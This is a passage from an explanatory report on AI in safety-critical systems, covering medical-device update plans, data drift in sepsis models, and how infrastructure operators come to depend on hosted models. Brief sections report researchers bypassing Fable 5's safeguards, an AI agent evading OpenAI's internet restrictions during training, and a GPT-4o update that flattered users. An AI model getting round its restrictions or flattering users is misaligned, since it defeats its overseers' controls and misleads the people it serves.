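2. The company collects brand B scans from several hospitals, and specialists mark the bleeds. It sets aside 500 scans with bleeding, and 500 without, that the network will never see in training.
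3. The plan sets the pass marks before training begins. The company must be able to claim with reasonable confidence that the new version finds at least 88 per cent of bleeds on brand B. There are also limits on false alarms and on any loss of accuracy on brand A.
4. The retrained network finds 460 of the 500 bleeds, or 92 per cent. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.92 − 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 0.896

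This is above 88 per cent, so the network passes. If it had found 92 bleeds out of 100, the lower end would have been 86.7 per cent and it would have failed.

5. The network also passes the false-alarm and brand A tests. The company gives it a new version number, tells hospitals what has changed and releases it to a few of them first. It keeps the old version ready in case the new one does badly.

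If the network fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants to use it on children as well, it must submit a new application because the intended use would change.

The plan has to prevent inadequate networks from passing the tests through repeated attempts or through small losses that add up over several updates. If an inadequate network has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a company that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. If the tests allow each version to find one percentage point fewer bleeds than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 90 to 80 per cent without failing a test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this cumulative loss. The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX found a similar weakness in how the FAA assessed changes that accumulate.

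The guidance also allows plans in which software updates itself, but the manufacturer has to specify the changes and tests in advance. In effect, the FDA reviews the procedure once, whereas under the FAA's approach every new version needs its own safety evidence.

### AI in nuclear plants

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators set out common principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They would judge AI mainly by the consequences of its failure and by how much it can do without human intervention. They expected developers to keep using existing nuclear standards where applicable, since standards for AI in nuclear plants did not yet exist.

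The regulators also noted that the chance of an AI component failing is hard to quantify, which is a serious obstacle to using one in a reactor's protection system. British regulators were already wary of strong reliability claims even for programs that engineers could read line by line. The joint principles favour designs in which other parts of the plant can contain an AI failure. For example, a plant might use a model to warn of a worn pump while conventional equipment can still shut down the reactor.

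When the regulators published the paper, they had not announced approval of AI for any reactor protection system. That November, Pacific Gas and Electric announced a more modest use at Diablo Canyon in California, where an AI tool helps staff search the plant's documents. The tool does not control the reactor, though a wrong answer could still mislead an engineer.

### What freezing leaves unsolved

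Freezing a model preserves the behaviour that engineers tested, but the conditions in which it operates can still change. Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives after training, or in what those inputs mean. For example, a frozen model may perform worse after a hospital buys a new scanner or begins treating older patients.

A model's performance can fall even if it handles each patient as well as before. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of patients with a disease and falsely flags 10 per cent of those without it.

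| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

If the disease becomes five times rarer, staff will find that five in six alarms are false, and they may start to ignore them.

American hospitals saw a real change of this kind in 2020. Many used a model from Epic, which makes software for health records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) studied its alerts at 24 hospitals as the Covid-19 pandemic began. Patient numbers fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. According to Finlayson and colleagues (2021), the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

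The alert counts do not show exactly how much accuracy fell. Many Covid patients were gravely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. The model also had problems before the pandemic. In a separate study of Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019, Wong and colleagues found that it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. The FDA had not reviewed the model. A proper review before the pandemic might have caught these problems, but it could not have tested the model on Covid patients.

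A frozen model's faults can also persist long after they are discovered. If the model misses a certain kind of bleed, every hospital using that version has the same weakness until an update arrives. An attacker also has more time to study a frozen model and look for inputs that fool it.

Age can make a simple chip easier to inspect, but not a neural network. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is tiny by current standards, but nobody can check its roughly 60 million parameters one by one, as enthusiasts have checked the transistors of the 6502 chip. An old network may have a useful service record and well-known faults. These are reasons to trust it in familiar conditions, but they are not enough to predict how it will respond to new ones.

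### When controlled updates are safer

The argument for updates is that drift harms many people a little, while a bad update may harm them only until someone withdraws it. In an invented example, a model misses 10 per cent of cases at first and one percentage point more each year. Over six years, it would miss an average of 13 per cent if frozen, or 11 per cent if an update every two years restored the original rate.

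Now suppose both updates go wrong, each raising the miss rate by a further ten points for three months before the manufacturer fixes it. The average rises only to about 11.8 per cent, so updating is still better than freezing.

That result depends on finding a bad update within months and tolerating the extra errors until then. A hospital can have doctors read every scan as well, which gives it a chance to notice a bad update. A flight-control update that could make an aircraft dive has to be found before the first flight. Regulators therefore have good reason to permit planned updates in medical software sooner than in flight controls.

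Freezing suits models like the Collins network, which stands in for a calculation about aircraft performance that changes little from year to year. Engineers can also compare the network with the original algorithm on as many inputs as they like. A sepsis model can drift when the mix of patients or the way doctors treat them changes, so its manufacturer should expect to update it. Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it.

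Local training of this kind can fit a model to each hospital, but it splits the service record among many versions. Sending every hospital the same update keeps a single record, though a mistake in the update could affect them all at once. To limit that risk, a manufacturer can start with a few hospitals and compare the update's results with those of the old version before sending it to the rest. The old version also has to remain approved and compatible with the hospitals' other systems, as L103+ was for the A320, so that they can go back to it.

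## Infrastructure that relies on remotely hosted AI models

A hospital can return to an older version of a hosted model only if the provider still offers that version.

### How operators come to depend on a hosted model

Few utilities would knowingly let a model on another company's computers run their pumps. They are more likely to get there gradually:

1. A supplier adds an AI feature to software that the utility already uses. The software sends readings to a hosted model and displays its forecast.
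2. Staff compare the forecast with their own. After several good months they stop making their own.
3. Managers rewrite procedures around the forecast and connect other programs to it.
4. The supplier lets the software act on the forecast automatically, because staff almost always approve it.

The utility depends on the model by the third step, before anyone has given the model control. A hospital could come to depend on software that sorts scans by urgency in the same way, and a railway could come to depend on software that assigns crews.

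The utility may not know whose model it uses. It contracts with a software supplier, which buys from an AI developer, and the developer may deliver the model through a cloud company. Any of the three can interrupt the service. New equipment can also introduce AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with security agencies in six allied countries, notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. An operator that replaces a worn-out controller with such a device could therefore lose an air gap.

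### How hosted models change or disappear

A provider can change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. A model's answers can also get worse by accident. In August 2025 this began to happen to some users of Anthropic's Claude models, although Anthropic had not released new versions. The company later found three faults in the systems that delivered the models. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's own tests had not detected the drop in quality.

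Providers also retire models. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did so about ten weeks later, when the newer of its two versions had been available for about a year. Customers can also lose access to models they have adapted to their own work through extra training, known as fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, according to the blog post *OpenAI Winds Down Fine-Tuning Platform by Early 2027* (ypyl, 2026). Existing custom models will run only until OpenAI retires the versions they came from, so their owners will have to find another way to adapt a replacement.

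Outages are usually much shorter. On 4 March 2026, software that used OpenAI's models had errors and delays for about 30 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traced this to a scheduling system that carried out a large batch of queued actions at once and left too little capacity for several models. On 20 April, some users, mainly in South America, India and Europe, had trouble using ChatGPT or logging in to other OpenAI products for up to 102 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). An operator who kept a second OpenAI model as a backup could have lost both on either day.

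A commercial dispute can cut off customers who have no part in it. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, the maker of a programming tool. Press reports had said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's chief executive said his company had less than five days' notice, and some of its users lost direct access to Claude. A utility could face the same problem if a rival of its AI provider bought its software supplier.

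### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order caused a much longer interruption in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that a small group of organisations used for cyber defence. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order gave no specific details of the security concern.

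Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws. Because the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, it cut off Americans as well. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer to regain access.

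Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few if any essential services can have depended on it. The same order against a model that operators had used for a year could have done much more harm.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June could therefore send it the same request in July and get an answer from a different model.

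Switching to another provider might not have solved the problem. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, OpenAI said that customers would need US government clearance to use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). Using two American providers gives an operator little protection if the same government can restrict both. Providers can also run short of capacity. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for that plan in September because of demand for its newest model, Astra. An operator who waits for an emergency before opening an account with another provider may have to wait for access.

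### OpenAI's September pause

In late September 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

The pause was probably internal, although "tool-based use" could also describe what many customers do. The Associated Press report, published by the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), describes a pause in training and mentions no customer who lost access. After an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused frontier-model runs in its own research clusters if they could execute code.

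An internal pause may still affect customers if it delays the replacement for a model that is about to retire. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, and it may do so quickly. Under procedures that Forlini (2026) described in August, OpenAI must stop a training run or evaluation if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A similar rule for models in public use would give operators very little time to switch.

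### What seven weeks of service can show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median model to lead its capability index held the lead for about seven weeks. An operator who always wants the strongest model would have to switch about that often, but customers can usually keep using a model for much longer.

Suppose that 1,000 identical installations run a model for seven weeks without a failure. Together they accumulate

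1,000 × 49 × 24 = 1,176,000 hours

By the zero-failure bound, this supports a claim of no more than about 2.6 failures per million hours.

| Installations | Time without a failure | Total hours | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 weeks | 1,176 | 1 in 392 hours |
| 1,000 | 7 weeks | 1.2 million | 1 in 392,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 8.8 million | 1 in 2.9 million hours |
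| 1,000 | 20 years | 175 million | 1 in 58 million hours |

Seven weeks would be enough to meet the usual aviation limit on major failures, one per 100,000 hours, but would fall short of the target for catastrophic failures by a factor of about 2,500.

The total also overstates the evidence about outages. All 1,000 installations use the same provider, so an outage stops them together. Their combined record therefore covers only 1,176 hours of that provider's service, which is enough to rule out only outages more frequent than about one every 16 days. Wrong answers are a different problem because staff may not notice them. If a model underestimates the demand for water, for example, staff may blame the weather.

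A failure can also be harder to investigate once the provider has retired the hosted model involved. Engineers could rerun Ariane 5's software to reproduce its fault, but a utility cannot rerun a retired model, even if it has kept a record of every question and answer.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025. They want operators to first consider whether an established technology would do the job. Where AI is suitable, they distinguish small predictive models, which might spot a failing pump, from large language models, which they expect operators to use mainly in business systems. Language models can invent facts, and CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

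The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a lasting connection back in. This limits what an attacker who takes over the AI service can reach. But the model's answer then has to return some other way, such as by an employee reading it and entering the new settings. That works for a daily plan but is too slow for a decision the equipment needs within seconds.

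Operators should also negotiate with suppliers before they buy. The agencies suggest asking where a product's models run, whether it can work without the internet, and how the operator can turn off its AI features. They also call for a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control, with performance limits that determine when to switch.

The agencies recommend both regular updates and thorough testing away from live equipment, but it can be hard to do both. An operator who needs six weeks to test each version would learn little from using it if they had to adopt a new one every seven weeks. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards mainly suit office systems, so operators have little help in deciding how much testing is enough.

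The guidance is not legally binding. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed it on to the water industry the next day, with a warning that attackers were increasingly targeting control systems. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert Lee, who helped investigate the 2015 attack in Ukraine, predicts that some AI suppliers will fail or merge. He wants operators to ask what would happen to their AI service if its supplier went bankrupt or was taken over, and how they would run without it.

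### AI already in control rooms

The clearest example of AI in direct control is at a chemical plant, where the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a model control part of a distillation process for 35 days in early 2022. The plant later adopted the model for regular use. The model worked through the plant's own control system, so this is evidence that AI can control a process, but not that operators can rely on a hosted service. According to CISA, some modern industrial controllers also run small models to detect faults or balance loads.

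Lee reports early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in energy and mining, including discussions about battery, solar and wind farms. He does not name the operators. His company, Dragos, sells security monitoring for industrial equipment, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the risks. Higgins (2025) writes in *Air traffic control isn’t the place for AI, aviation CEO says* that most air traffic control towers already use AI to assist staff, but gives no source and does not explain what counts as AI. None of these accounts identifies a hosted language model that directly controls pumps, breakers or aircraft.

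### Four designs for a water utility

A hypothetical utility supplies 40 million litres of water a day (all figures in this example are invented). Its pumps fill tanks that hold 20 million litres. Each evening a hosted model forecasts the next day's demand and proposes when to run the pumps to use cheap electricity, which saves $160,000 a year.

The utility can wait out a half-hour outage and ask for the schedule again. But if the pumps stopped because no schedule arrived, the tanks would last only 12 hours. A wrong schedule is also dangerous. If the model underestimated demand by a quarter, the pumps would supply only 30 million litres a day, and full tanks would be empty after two days.

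The utility could pay for an older version of the model that the provider promises not to alter, and test each new version before switching. This prevents most unexpected changes, but not faults in how the provider runs the model, such as the one that affected Claude Sonnet 4. An older version would have stayed available during the Fable 5 suspension, but it might have failed in OpenAI's March outage. The utility also gives up the improvements in newer versions, and still has to switch when the provider retires the old one. If the provider gives ten weeks' notice and testing takes four, the utility has six weeks to choose a replacement and adapt its software.

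Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets the utility run a copy on its own computers. The developer cannot switch that copy off remotely, and plant readings can stay inside the utility. The utility has to buy and maintain the computers, check for drift and install security fixes itself. It also gives up many of the strongest models, because their developers offer them only as hosted services. That may matter little for forecasting water demand, which a small specialised model can do.

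Float switches in the tanks, which the model could not override, could start the pumps at 30 per cent and stop them at 95 per cent. With the bad forecast above, full tanks would reach 30 per cent after about 34 hours and the pumps would start. An employee could also approve each schedule, but someone who has approved hundreds of good ones may stop reading them carefully, and the switches work even if nobody is paying attention. The utility would lose some freedom to run the tanks low when electricity is expensive. The switches would also keep water in the tanks if no schedule arrived, but running on an emergency limit for weeks would leave little reserve for a fire or a broken main.

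The utility could keep a simple backup rule that doesn't use AI, starting the pumps when the tanks fall to 60 per cent and stopping them at 90 per cent. The control system would switch to this rule if no valid schedule arrived by midnight. Using it one day a month would test the equipment and keep staff in practice, but would reduce the yearly savings by about $5,300. A 19-day suspension would then cost about $8,300 in lost savings, and customers would still have water.

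| Problem | Fixed older version | Local copy | Protection AI cannot override | Tested path without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected change | Usually helps | Prevents it | Limits the harm | Helps once someone notices |
| Retirement | Delays it | Prevents it | Short-term help | Replaces the model |
| Outage or suspension | Sometimes helps | Avoids it | Short-term help | Replaces the model |
| Supplier dispute | Little help | Usually helps | Short-term help | Replaces the model |
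| Wrong forecast | No help | No help | Limits the harm | Helps once someone notices |

The float switches and the simple rule are the best place to start because together they cover every problem in the table and cost little. The utility can then choose between a hosted and a local model mainly on price and quality.

However, the simple rule must still work as the city's demand for water grows. If good forecasts let the utility postpone building another tank, the rule may no longer supply enough water on the hottest days. The utility would then depend on the model even if its staff practised working without it every month. Other services may have no adequate way to operate without AI. A hospital that has come to need AI to get through its scans cannot quickly hire more specialists, so a local copy of the model would be more useful to it than to the water utility.

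### Should AI stay out of critical control?

Patrick Arnzen, who runs the flight-training company Thrust Flight, told Higgins that aviation should "never really give the full reins to a computer". He accepts AI as an assistant but argues that air traffic control is too complex for AI to react quickly enough. The objection about speed is weak, since computers already react faster than people in many control systems. His better argument is that controllers take years to develop the instinct the job needs. That instinct may matter most in situations that a model's training did not cover.

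The software architect Aman Sardana would let AI take part in critical work if engineers treat it as an unreliable part of a reliable system. *Mission-Critical AI* (Sardana, 2026) recommends switching to fixed rules or human control when the model becomes uncertain. This requires a way to recognise a bad answer. A float switch can detect a nearly empty tank, but no equally simple device can judge a controller's whole plan for a busy airport. Arnzen's caution is therefore justified where no such check exists, but where one does, an outright ban on AI control gives up benefits for little extra safety.

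Another view is that AI adoption will be slow whatever anyone recommends. Arnzen points to heavy regulation and old equipment in aviation. Lee sees the opposite in industry, where strong pressure from executives and investors to adopt AI may lead companies to shorten their testing. Both could be right, because regulators examine a flight computer much more closely than planning software. But slow approval of AI that directly controls equipment would not prevent dependence, which can begin with planning software.

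Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay can cost lives. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied an AI system that warned of sepsis at five American hospitals. Among the patients with sepsis whom it flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. The study was not randomised, and staff who responded quickly may have given better care in other ways. But if the warnings accounted for part of the difference, hospitals without the system were losing patients it could have saved. Epic's sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan, which is a reason to test such systems before relying on them, but testing also takes time.

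Delay can also leave defenders behind attackers, who do not wait for approval and can now use AI to find flaws in old code. When the US government suspended Mythos 5, organisations using it to protect their software lost access too. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, but others waited longer. Anthropic argues that defenders need certainty about access to powerful models. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but if weaker models could find the same flaws as Mythos 5, as it claims, the suspension did little to stop attackers.

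These are good reasons to use AI, but an operator can act on them without putting a hosted model in control. A hospital can run a sepsis model on its own computers. A water utility can have the strongest hosted model search a copy of its control software for flaws, separate from the system that runs the pumps. If the provider withdrew that model, the search would stop without interrupting the water supply.
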